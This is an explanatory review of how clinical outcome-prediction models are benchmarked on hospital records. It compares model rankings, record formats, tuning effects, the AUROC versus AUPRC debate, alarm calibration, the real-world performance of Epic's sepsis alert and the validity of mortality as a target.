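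BEHRT's average score hides large differences between tasks. The model uses mainly diagnoses, which change slowly, and it ranked last overall in every setting. Its AUROC for circulatory failure within eight hours was 0.424, below chance. For death within 90 days of leaving hospital, it scored 0.907 on MIMIC-IV, fifth of the 12 models and only 0.016 behind the best. The correlation between prediction horizon and BEHRT's score was strong on the random MIMIC-IV tasks (0.805) but absent on NWICU (−0.135).

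Pretraining helped MEDS-EIC-AR more on NWICU than on MIMIC-IV, which has about fourteen times as many patients. The pretrained version beat the version without pretraining by 1.4 and 2.1 percentage points of AUROC on the two MIMIC-IV settings, and by 5.1 and 5.6 points on NWICU. This fits the results on EHRSHOT, where pretraining helped most when labels were scarce.

### How far to trust the ranking

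The study covers two American databases and scores models by AUROC alone. Pollet and McDermott trained each model once, so the effect of the random seed on the scores is unknown.

McDermott also wrote MEDS-EIC-AR and co-wrote MEDS-Tab, the two highest-scoring models in Pollet and McDermott's comparison. They deliberately included both as strong competitors but picked several others arbitrarily from 49 published approaches. They took precautions, such as giving each model its own coding agent and the same tests, and nothing in the results suggests that they favoured their own work.

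The data format may still have given those two models an advantage, because both were designed for MEDS, the format in which every model received its data. For models that expect particular clinical variables, Pollet and McDermott had to map the available codes to those variables as closely as they could, and an imperfect mapping would lower the score. A repeat of the comparison by a group with no stake in any of the models, on a database such as eICU, would be very useful.

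### Changing the format of the record

*Cross-Representation Benchmarking in Time-Series Electronic Health Records for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) compares ways of presenting the same patients' data to a model. The grid format has a row for each hour and a column for each variable, with gaps filled in. The event stream keeps every entry in order with its time. The text format describes the events in sentences for a language model.

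The table gives AUROCs. It shows the best of the four networks that used the grid. "Count" is XGBoost on event counts, and CLMBR is the pretrained model released with EHRSHOT. The two right-hand columns show the event-stream models after training on only 16 labelled examples.

| Task and data | Best grid network | Count | CLMBR | Count, 16 examples | CLMBR, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
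| Death in intensive care, MIMIC-IV | 0.806 | 0.830 | 0.857 | 0.530 | 0.598 |
| 25 conditions, MIMIC-IV | 0.700 | 0.848 | 0.782 | 0.553 | 0.549 |
| Readmission in 30 days, EHRSHOT | 0.666 | 0.685 | 0.691 | 0.679 | 0.736 |
| Pancreatic cancer in one year, EHRSHOT | 0.636 | 0.781 | 0.706 | 0.674 | 0.703 |

When trained on all the labels, both event-stream models beat every grid network on every task. Part of their lead may come from extra information rather than the format. The event streams kept all kinds of entries, while the grid left out variables that were missing more than 90% of the time and covered 24 hours for MIMIC-IV and the last seven days before discharge for EHRSHOT.

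For pancreatic cancer, which model did better depended on the number of labels. CLMBR led the count model by 0.029 with 16 examples, but the count model led by 0.075 with the full training set. For readmission, CLMBR scored higher with 16 examples (0.736) than with the full training set (0.691). More labels shouldn't make a model worse, so the 16 examples may have been a lucky draw, or the two training procedures may have differed.

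The grid networks did best on MIMIC-IV after the researchers removed variables missing more than about 95% to 97.5% of the time, but on EHRSHOT they did best with every variable kept. EHRSHOT includes care outside the ICU, where doctors order fewer tests, so a rare test is more likely to be informative.

Encoding the same data differently can also change the score, even with the same final model. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records*, predicted death in hospital from the first 24 hours of MIMIC-IV intensive care stays. They encoded the same vital signs and patient details in three ways and fitted a logistic regression to each version. Hourly averages gave an AUROC of 0.854, a GRU trained on these patients gave 0.878, and Moment, a general model pretrained on 13 million time series from many fields, gave 0.734.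 Adding radiology reports to the GRU version raised the AUROC by 0.016 to 0.894, a much smaller difference than the 0.144 between the best and worst encodings.

### How much does tuning matter?

A new method can also win because its inventors spent more effort on it than on the baseline. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes how this advantage builds up across a field. Once a kind of model becomes popular, more researchers tune it and find better settings. It improves partly because of this extra work, and nobody finds out how much the same work would have improved a less popular kind.

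Two cases from earlier sections show how much neglect can lower a model's score. The weak logistic regression of Uddin and colleagues scored about 0.12 below a properly built one, though on different test patients, and the LSTM that Wang and colleagues left untuned scored 0.17 below their tuned random forest. Both gaps are larger than almost any between well-built models.

Extra tuning of a method that already works well seems to matter less. In *A Domain-Structured Ensemble Framework for Perioperative Outcome Prediction* (2026), which predicts outcomes around surgery from 74 inputs, one boosting program reached an AUROC of 0.849 without tuning. XGBoost, a different boosting program, reached 0.827 after light tuning and 0.839 after a wider search. The wider search improved XGBoost, but not enough to make up for the difference between the two programs.

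Boosted trees can also lose when they have not been neglected. *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026) reports average AUROCs on ready-made health tables of 0.857 for logistic regression, 0.854 for XGBoost and 0.870 for TabPFN, the pretrained network that Knauer and Rodner ran on emergency visits. Scores vary by more than 0.1 around each average, so the ranking is uncertain. The average for LightGBM, another boosting program, rises from 0.853 when it is trained on the recorded outcomes to 0.865 when it is trained to imitate a pretrained network's predictions.

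### AUROC or AUPRC for rare outcomes?

Many researchers believe AUPRC is the better metric when few patients have the outcome. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) made the best-known case for precision-recall plots. Suppose a model flags 60% of patients with an outcome and 40% of those without it. If 10 of 20 patients have the outcome, 6 of the 10 flagged patients are real cases, a precision of 0.60. If only 5 of 20 have it, 3 of the 9 flagged patients are real cases, a precision of 0.33. The receiver operating characteristic plot looks the same in both situations, so a reader may not notice that most flagged patients in the second do not have the outcome.

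Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that AUROC's stability as outcomes become rarer is a strength. They simulated models of fixed quality on 10,000 cases, with the outcome present in half, a tenth or a hundredth of them. The AUROC stayed the same, while the AUPRC changed drastically. They also tried subtracting the chance level from AUPRC, dividing by it, or rescaling, but none of these made scores comparable across datasets. AUPRC expressed as a multiple of its chance level, a common shortcut, is therefore only a rough guide.

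On a shared benchmark, however, every model faces the same patients, so the share with the outcome cannot favour one model. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out what separates the two metrics in that case. (This is the same McDermott who compared the 12 models.) Let $t$ be the score of a randomly chosen patient with the outcome. Let $\text{FPR}(t)$ be the share of patients without the outcome who score above $t$, and let $P(s \ge t)$ be the share of all patients who score $t$ or more. Then

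$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big]$$

$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - P(y=0)\;\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(s \ge t)}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over patients with the outcome and $P(y=0)$ is the share of patients without it. The six patients at the start of this reference, ranked A to F, can serve as a check. Patients A and C had the outcome. Nobody without it ranked above A, and one of four ranked above C, so the AUROC is 1 − (0 + 0.25)/2, or 0.875. For AUPRC, C's 0.25 is divided by 0.5, because half of all patients rank as high as C or higher. The average becomes 0.25, and 1 − 0.667 × 0.25 is 0.833, the same as before.

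The division is the only difference that depends on the model. It gives more weight to false alarms near the top of the list, where few patients have been flagged so far. In an invented group of ten patients, two have the outcome, and a model ranks them second and sixth. A researcher can improve the ranking by swapping either the first and second patients or the fifth and sixth.

| Model | Ranks of the two patients with the outcome | AUROC | AUPRC |
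|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 and 6 | 0.688 | 0.417 |
| Top pair swapped | 1 and 6 | 0.750 | 0.667 |
| Lower pair swapped | 2 and 5 | 0.750 | 0.450 |

The two repairs raise AUROC by the same amount, but the repair at the top raises AUPRC more than seven times as much. A ward that can check only one patient should prefer the model with the top pair swapped. Catching both patients, however, would require checking six people with that model and five with the other.

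McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter, and that a rare outcome alone is no reason to prefer AUPRC. They recommend AUROC for comparing methods without a particular use in mind, and for screening, where a missed case can do serious harm. AUPRC suits tasks where false alarms are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, such as choosing a few molecules for laboratory tests.

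They also found that AUPRC can favour groups where the outcome is more common, because more of their patients rank near the top by predicted risk. In a simulation with rates of 5% and 1%, choosing models by AUPRC improved predictions mainly for the 5% group. In a more realistic version of the simulation, the AUROC of the 1% group fell. Results were mixed on four real datasets, including MIMIC, where the groups' rates differed less, but the effect grew with the difference between the rates.

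The belief they criticize spread with little support. A search of more than 1.5 million papers, with help from a language model, found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it, and another 135 cited only sources that do not make the claim.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, prefer AUROC to AUPRC. They object that AUPRC ignores the patients a model correctly does not flag, and that it mixes how well the model ranks patients with how useful the result is. They also reject Richardson and colleagues' suggested alternative, the partial AUROC, which covers only the part of the curve with few false alarms. But *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to metrics, still warns that AUROC can be deceptive for rare outcomes.

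McDermott and colleagues have the better argument about how to rank methods, because the outcome is equally rare for every model on a benchmark. Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that AUROC alone doesn't show how many alarms will be false, but precision at a stated cutoff measures this more directly than AUPRC does.

The choice of metric changes the rankings. These are the results for predicting death in intensive care on MIMIC-IV, from the comparison of record formats. The F1 scores use a cutoff at a predicted risk of 0.5.

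| Model | AUROC | AUPRC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLMBR | 0.857 | 0.330 | 0.241 |
| Count | 0.830 | 0.273 | 0.217 |
| Transformer | 0.806 | 0.264 | 0.244 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.806 | 0.289 | 0.248 |
| LSTM | 0.794 | 0.291 | 0.246 |
| RETAIN | 0.790 | 0.302 | 0.251 |

Excluding language models, RETAIN is last by AUROC, second by AUPRC and first by F1, while the count model is second by AUROC and last by F1. GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, had a higher F1 than RETAIN, at 0.254, which is why the study presents language models as competitive on this task. The language models answered only in categories, so they have no AUROC.

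Most of the F1 scores are too close to separate the models. F1 is also a weak basis for ranking models, because a model that ranks patients well can still score badly if its predicted risks are too high or too low for the cutoff. Van Calster and colleagues checked 32 measures against two criteria, and F1 was the only one that met neither. The first is that no model can score better on average than one with the correct probabilities. The second is that the measure either describes statistical performance alone or properly weighs the costs of errors.

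AUROC and AUPRC disagree less about broad trends. Bellamy and colleagues found no significant rise in the MIMIC-III scores by either metric.

### Choosing the tasks

Dehghani and colleagues tested how much the choice of tasks affects model rankings in other fields of machine learning. They took scores for about 55 models on the eight language tasks in SuperGLUE and averaged them over each of the 70 possible subsets of four tasks. The subsets produced six different winners and almost 60 different top-three rankings. On a set of 19 image tasks, the ranking of 32 models on a single task had an average correlation of about 0.60 with their ranking on all 19, and for some tasks the correlation was negative.

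*The Benchmark Lottery* argues that whether the field accepts a method depends partly on luck, because the method has to suit the benchmarks already in use. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, involve comparing two pieces of text, which suits one family of models. Reviewers expect results on the established benchmarks, so a method better suited to other tasks may never be evaluated fairly.

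MEDS-Tab-large won in all four clinical settings. The 12 clinical models differ far more from one another than the language models did, with averages from 0.59 to 0.87, and large gaps persist when the tasks change. Where the gap is small, the ranking still depends on the choice of tasks. On the random MIMIC-IV tasks, MEDS-Tab-large and the fine-tuned MOTOR have the same average to four decimal places. Leaving out any one of three tasks would put MOTOR ahead, while leaving out any one of the other seven would put MEDS-Tab-large ahead.

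The ranking in such a case also depends on how the scores are combined. MOTOR had the higher AUROC on seven of those ten tasks, so it would rank first by number of tasks won, but MEDS-Tab-large made up the difference with larger leads on the other three. Dehghani and colleagues point out that a plain average favours models that do well across all tasks over models that are excellent at a few, and a hospital may need a model for only one task.

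### Which choices change the winner?

Some benchmark choices raise or lower every model's score together, and others change how the models rank. The table sorts the choices that have been tested in controlled comparisons, including several from earlier sections.

| Choice | Effect on scores | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of sepsis onset, MIMIC-III | up to 0.064 for one model | none among three models |
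| Database, MIMIC-IV or NWICU, expert tasks | all 12 models lower on NWICU | first and second place unchanged, middle reordered |
| Share of patients with the outcome | changes AUPRC, leaves AUROC alone | none by AUROC in simulations |
| Raw or grouped variables, MIMIC-III, tested on later years | up to 0.17 for one model | logistic regression moves from last of four to second |
| Curated or very wide inputs, XGBoost | 0.064 on average | from sixth of 12 to first |
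| 16 labels or all of them | up to 0.30 for one model | winner changes on one task clearly |
| AUROC, AUPRC or F1 | not comparable | last place by AUROC becomes first by F1 |
| Which tasks to average | varies | winner changes when the leaders are close |

The choices in the first three rows can mislead readers who compare scores from different papers, and a shared benchmark largely removes that problem. The choices in the lower rows are harder to deal with because they can decide which method wins even when everyone uses the same benchmark correctly. For example, giving every model the same 17 variables makes the comparison fair for those inputs, but it also excludes the wide tables used to get the best result of 2026. Nobody who kept to the default MIMIC-III data could have discovered that those tables help.

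## What does a benchmark score say about use in a hospital?

Shared benchmarks help researchers find out which ways of building a model tend to predict well. A hospital deciding whether to switch on a sepsis alert needs to know how one trained model performs on its own patients, at the cutoff its nurses will use, though people often use the benchmark score to answer that question too.

### Methods and models

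Salaudeen, Dorner and Hase (2025), in *On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models*, distinguish two uses of a benchmark. Evaluating methods means comparing algorithms under controlled conditions. Only the order of the scores has to be right, so a distortion that affects every model equally does no harm. Evaluating a model means judging one finished system, so the score itself has to be right. That score can be misleading if the training and test data overlap or if the benchmark task differs from the intended use.

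Simple formulas and synthetic experiments show that confusing the two uses can reverse the ranking of methods. In hospital data, this could happen if a released pretrained model had been trained on records from some of the test patients and its competitor had not.

Outside medicine, the ranking of models has often held up better than their scores, as it did on the rebuilt ImageNet test. But Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, warns that the ranking can also change, for example when some developers train towards the test more than others. In Pollet and McDermott's comparison, the ranking held only partly between Boston and Chicago.

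Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that each further conclusion drawn from a score depends on additional conditions. The table applies this argument to gradient boosting's AUROC of 0.880 for the critical outcome in the Boston emergency benchmark.

| Conclusion | About | What it needs besides the score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting beats logistic regression on these visits | method | a lead too large to be chance |
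| Gradient boosting suits triage data in general | method | the same order on other hospitals' data, with equal tuning |
| No method could do much better on triage data | task | varied methods, enough data and all the relevant inputs |
| This trained model will score about 0.88 elsewhere | model | a test on the other hospital's patients |
| Its alerts will catch most critical patients | model | counts of missed patients and false alarms at the chosen cutoff, on local patients |
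| Its alerts will help patients | model in use | a trial |

Scores on the MIMIC-III mortality task have been flat, but most come from models using the same 17 variables, so they can't show that mortality prediction has reached its limit.

### The same AUROC with different alarms

In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients on a ward will deteriorate. A doctor visits every patient with a predicted risk of at least 15%. Each of three models sorts the patients into a few risk groups.

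| Model | Predicted risk (patients in the group, of whom deteriorate) | AUROC | Flagged | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% (100, 40); 10% (500, 50); 2.5% (400, 10) | 0.75 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 80%; 20%; 5% (same groups as A) | 0.75 | 600 | 10 | 510 |
| C | 20% (450, 90); 1.8% (550, 10) | 0.75 | 450 | 10 | 360 |

Models A and B rank the patients identically, but A is calibrated, meaning its predicted risks match the actual rates, while B's predicted risks are twice as high. Halving B's predictions would make them match A's, so a hospital could correct B using a sample of its own outcomes, without training a new model. C is also calibrated, but it groups the patients differently, so no rescaling would make its predictions match A's.

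By choosing a cutoff of 15%, the ward accepts 85 false alarms for every 15 patients caught, or about 5.7 per patient. Dividing a model's false alarms by 5.7 gives the number of catches they offset. Model A catches 40 patients and its false alarms offset 11, a net gain of 29. Model C catches 90 and its false alarms offset 64, a net gain of 26. Model B also catches 90, but its 510 false alarms offset all 90, so the ward would do as well with no model.

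With a cutoff of 5%, C would be the better choice, because A would flag its middle group too and catch the same 90 patients as C, with 150 more false alarms.

Real models show similar gaps. *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* (Keoliya, Choi and colleagues, October 2025) introduced CAREBench, a benchmark of six tasks on MIMIC-IV, MC-MED and EHRSHOT. For death in hospital on MIMIC-IV, a random forest had an AUROC of 0.807 and XGBoost had 0.812. At a cutoff of 50%, their F1 scores were 0.00 and 0.30. An F1 of 0.00 means the forest correctly flagged almost none of the patients who died, probably because it rarely gave anyone a risk above 50%. A lower cutoff might have made it useful.

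In predicting transfer from the emergency department to intensive care within six hours, XGBoost and a GPT-2 network had almost the same AUROC (0.887 and 0.888), but their AUPRCs were 0.787 and 0.535. Although 9% of patients were transferred, the random forest reached an AUPRC of 0.836 with an AUROC of only 0.868. To get both figures, it must have ranked most of the transferred patients at the very top and the remaining transferred patients little better than chance. An input that reveals some of the transfers would produce this pattern, so the methods alone may not explain the gap between trees and networks.

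### Do the risks stay steady during a stay?

A ward monitor recalculates a patient's risk many times, while most benchmarks score each prediction separately. A risk that jumps between 20% and 70% without any change in the patient would soon teach nurses to ignore it. Keoliya and colleagues therefore measure how fast the risk moves:

$$L_c = \frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{(t,t')\in T_c}\frac{|f(x_{\le t})-f(x_{\le t'})|}{|t-t'|}$$

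Here $f(x_{\le t})$ is the risk that the model calculates from all data up to time $t$, and $T_c$ is the set of pairs of times no more than ten minutes apart. Clinical experts helped choose the ten-minute limit, because large swings in so short a time are implausible. The pairs come from a window between half an hour and four hours on either side of the prediction time. If time is in hours, a rise from 0.30 to 0.40 in ten minutes counts as 0.6, and lower values mean steadier risks.

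The table gives AUROC and $L_c$ for two of the six tasks. Mamba is a network designed for long sequences. The forecasting version of GPT-2 predicts the next entries in the record one by one and derives the risk from them. Qwen3-32B is a general language model that was not trained on these patients and output a risk directly.

| Model | Very high potassium within an hour, EHRSHOT | Death in hospital within 12 hours, MIMIC-IV |
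|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.624 / 0.018 | 0.812 / 0.010 |
| Random forest | 0.646 / 0.009 | 0.807 / 0.020 |
| Mamba | 0.775 / 0.017 | 0.787 / 0.028 |
| GPT-2 | 0.812 / 0.022 | 0.760 / 0.032 |
| GPT-2, forecasting | 0.784 / 0.000 | 0.711 / 0.000 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.717 / 10.666 | 0.861 / 0.304 |

The language model predicted death most accurately but was the least steady, by a factor of about ten. Keoliya and colleagues tested it on only one of their five folds, and newer language models may behave differently. The tree models were steady partly because they used summaries of 30 variables, so a single new reading changed little.

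A serious weakness of the measure is that a model that gave every patient the same risk all day would get a perfect score of zero. The forecasting GPT-2 was nearly this steady, but it was the least accurate model for death in hospital. Keoliya and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't allow for real changes in the patient's condition, and that scores tend to be worse on datasets with more frequent measurements. The measure can therefore identify an erratic model, but a low value alone isn't a reason to use a model.

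### Epic's sepsis alert in practice

The first version of Epic's sepsis alert is the best-known case of a deployed model that performed poorly. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

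In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers criticized Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis. The sepsis meta-analysis found that models with code-based labels tend to score higher. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic replied that Michigan had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. This is a fair point about the false alarms, but it can't explain the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. A lower threshold should also have caught more sepsis cases, yet the model missed two thirds of them.

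The most recent prospective evidence concerns the second, locally trained version of the sepsis model. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using this version, while more than 100 organizations still ran the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026, covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems just after they switched to the new version. The study used Sepsis-3 as the label and compared the sites at the cutoff that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

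| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cutoff needed (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters that had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures held up fairly well. At every site, the new version also beat the old one, which scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

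But the AUROC would have been a poor guide for setting up the alert. If Michigan had copied Emory's cutoff of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, yet a smaller share of its alerts was correct than of Oregon's, where sepsis was over three times as common. When the researchers scored single predictions of sepsis within 12 hours, they found that staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one true case.

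The excluded patients met the sepsis criteria in their first hour, without a blood count, and Epic advises against using the score in that situation. If they count as missed, the alert caught about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases ahead of time, compared with 60% when they are excluded.

Doctors could see the alerts during the study. An alert may prompt the cultures and antibiotics that define Sepsis-3, which would make the model look more accurate. The researchers think the effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change after the switch and the sites had already used the older alerts. They did not measure whether patients did better.

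### Should one model work everywhere?

Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, argue that most clinical models should not have to work at other hospitals, though much medical research treats success elsewhere as the proof that a model is valid. A trained model is a set of rules learned under particular conditions, and much of what makes it accurate reflects local practice. A model that has to work everywhere must give up those local signals and may end up mediocre at many hospitals.

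Futoma and colleagues imagine that hospital A builds a model to find patients at risk of a contagious infection. In a prospective study there, the model helps to prevent outbreaks. It then fails at hospital B, which, unlike hospital A, has no programme to control antibiotic use. They argue that hospital A should keep using the model. The hospital's staff need to know that the model works on their later patients and why it works, so that they can update it if the antibiotic policy changes.

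The argument is convincing about individual models, but it rests mostly on invented cases, and the supposed trade-off between local and general performance is not universal. Models trained across many eICU hospitals transferred well to new ones, but *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* reports that simpler models trained only on local data often beat complex models trained elsewhere. The success of Epic's second version, which hospitals train locally, also fits the argument. It doesn't prove it, because Epic changed the type of model and the sepsis label at the same time, and the 2026 study did not test the model without local training.

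Panch and Celi, who wrote this critique with three others, had defended shared benchmarks three months earlier in *Yes, but will it work for my patients?* (Panch, Pollard and colleagues, 2020). That paper supports benchmarks because they allow like-for-like comparison and make results reproducible. It also calls for every hospital to validate models locally, on data as messy as its live records. Even local validation doesn't guarantee that a model will stay accurate. The paper cites a kidney injury model at Veterans Administration hospitals that began to overestimate risk within a few years, by a growing margin.

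The two positions are compatible. Futoma and colleagues accept that hospital B can use what hospital A learned about preparing data and about training and testing a model, and a shared benchmark can test those lessons. Bellamy and colleagues take the critique to suggest that a benchmark can drive progress in methods or in implementation, "but not both". A hospital could use the shared rankings to choose two or three methods, train them on its own records and compare them on its most recent patients. This takes more work than buying a finished model, and a small hospital may have too few cases to do it well.

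### Is death in hospital a sound target?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people claim it measures. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, borrow the idea from psychology, where researchers have to show, for example, that a depression questionnaire measures depression. They also describe criterion validity, which is how well scores agree with an outside measure such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis, and content validity, which is how fully the test covers its subject. They write about exam questions for language models, but the same checks apply to prediction tasks.

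Mortality seems easy to justify as a benchmark outcome, because hospitals record deaths reliably and nobody disputes their importance. But a high AUROC for mortality doesn't by itself show that a model identifies the sickest patients or those who need attention, although that claim usually accompanies the score. Futoma and colleagues point out that many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop treatment, so a mortality model largely learns which patients are likely to have treatment withdrawn. If a hospital used such a model to ration ventilators, it could make the predictions come true by denying ventilators to patients the model expected to die.

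Death in hospital also fails the check on content. For the same encounters, the 2026 sepsis study reports 405 deaths in hospital and 541 deaths within 30 days at Emory, and 187 and 338 at Michigan. Deaths in hospital therefore equalled 75% of the 30-day figure at Emory and 55% at Michigan. The label depends on where patients die as well as on how ill they are, so discharge practices may explain part of any difference in scores between hospitals.

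These faults matter less when comparing methods, because every model is evaluated on the same labels. Predicting mortality is acceptable for such comparisons if it is one of several tasks, but a high score on it is weak evidence that a model finds patients whom doctors could still help.

Researchers could measure the size of this problem by rescoring existing mortality models on MIMIC-IV without the patients who had a palliative care or do-not-resuscitate code. These codes were among the strongest predictors in the study by Ramadan and colleagues. They are recorded too late to define a cohort at the bedside, but they would work for this check. If the AUROC fell sharply, much of what the models had learned would be about decisions to stop treatment.
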